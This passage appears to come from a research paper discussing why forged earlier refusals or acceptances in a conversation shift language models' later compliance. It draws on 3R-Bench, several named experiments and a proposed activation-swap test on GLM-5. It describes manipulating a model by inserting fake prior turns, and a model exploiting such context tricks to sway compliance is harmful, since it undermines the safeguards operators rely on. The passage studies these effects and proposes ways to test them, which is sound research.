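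### Which explanation fits the experiments?

The idea that a model simply continues the pattern of its earlier answers fits the evidence worst. In 3R-Bench, a benchmark of computer security questions, models still answered almost every clearly harmless question after two forged refusals. In Jordan's experiments, answering a harmless question made all nine models less likely to give a loaded opinion, and refusing an unrelated request made two Opus models more likely to give one.

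Reusing content can explain only part of the results, because the unrelated conversation in 3R-Bench, about resetting a password, contained nothing for the model to reuse. Refusals can also supply content. Jordan found that Opus 5 ended 90% of its refusals of the inflated request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66% for Haiku 4.5. When the offer covered the smaller request, the odds of compliance were about five times as high. This link disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused, so the offer may not be the cause. Inserting the same refusal with and without an offer would show whether it is.

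The strong effect of refusals makes sense if the model treats its earlier reply as evidence of whether the request is acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that assistants refuse half of all unacceptable requests and 5% of acceptable ones. A refusal is then ten times as likely for an unacceptable request, so it divides the odds that the request is acceptable by ten. An acceptance is only 1.9 times as likely for an acceptable request (95% against 50%), so it multiplies those odds by 1.9. Refusals are stronger evidence than acceptances whenever assistants rarely refuse acceptable requests and often accept unacceptable ones. Treating the reply as evidence would also explain why harmless questions were unaffected, since there was already little doubt that they were acceptable.

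This account can explain the 26-point gap that Yang and colleagues found between the password conversation and the refusals only if the refusals caused the whole gap. Even a strict assistant would help with a password, so that conversation should give the model little evidence that the assistant is a more helpful one.

Neither account predicts the differences between model families. An unrelated refusal raised compliance on the two Opus models and lowered it on five others, which would not happen if a refusal always made the assistant seem stricter. In Armstrong's results, training and instructions changed whether an earlier answer made the next one more likely to be yes or no, which suggests how this could happen. But those were small effects of harmless answers in open models. Any mechanism proposed for the commercial models in Jordan's study is a guess based on their behaviour.

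The open model GLM-5 would be good for testing these ideas because it had the largest gap in 3R-Bench between compliance after forged refusals and after forged acceptances. Researchers could measure its refusal score just before the final reply in both versions of a conversation, then swap the two scores without changing the text. If the compliance rates also swapped, the refusal signal would account for the effect. If the gap stayed the same, the earlier replies must be affecting compliance in some other way.
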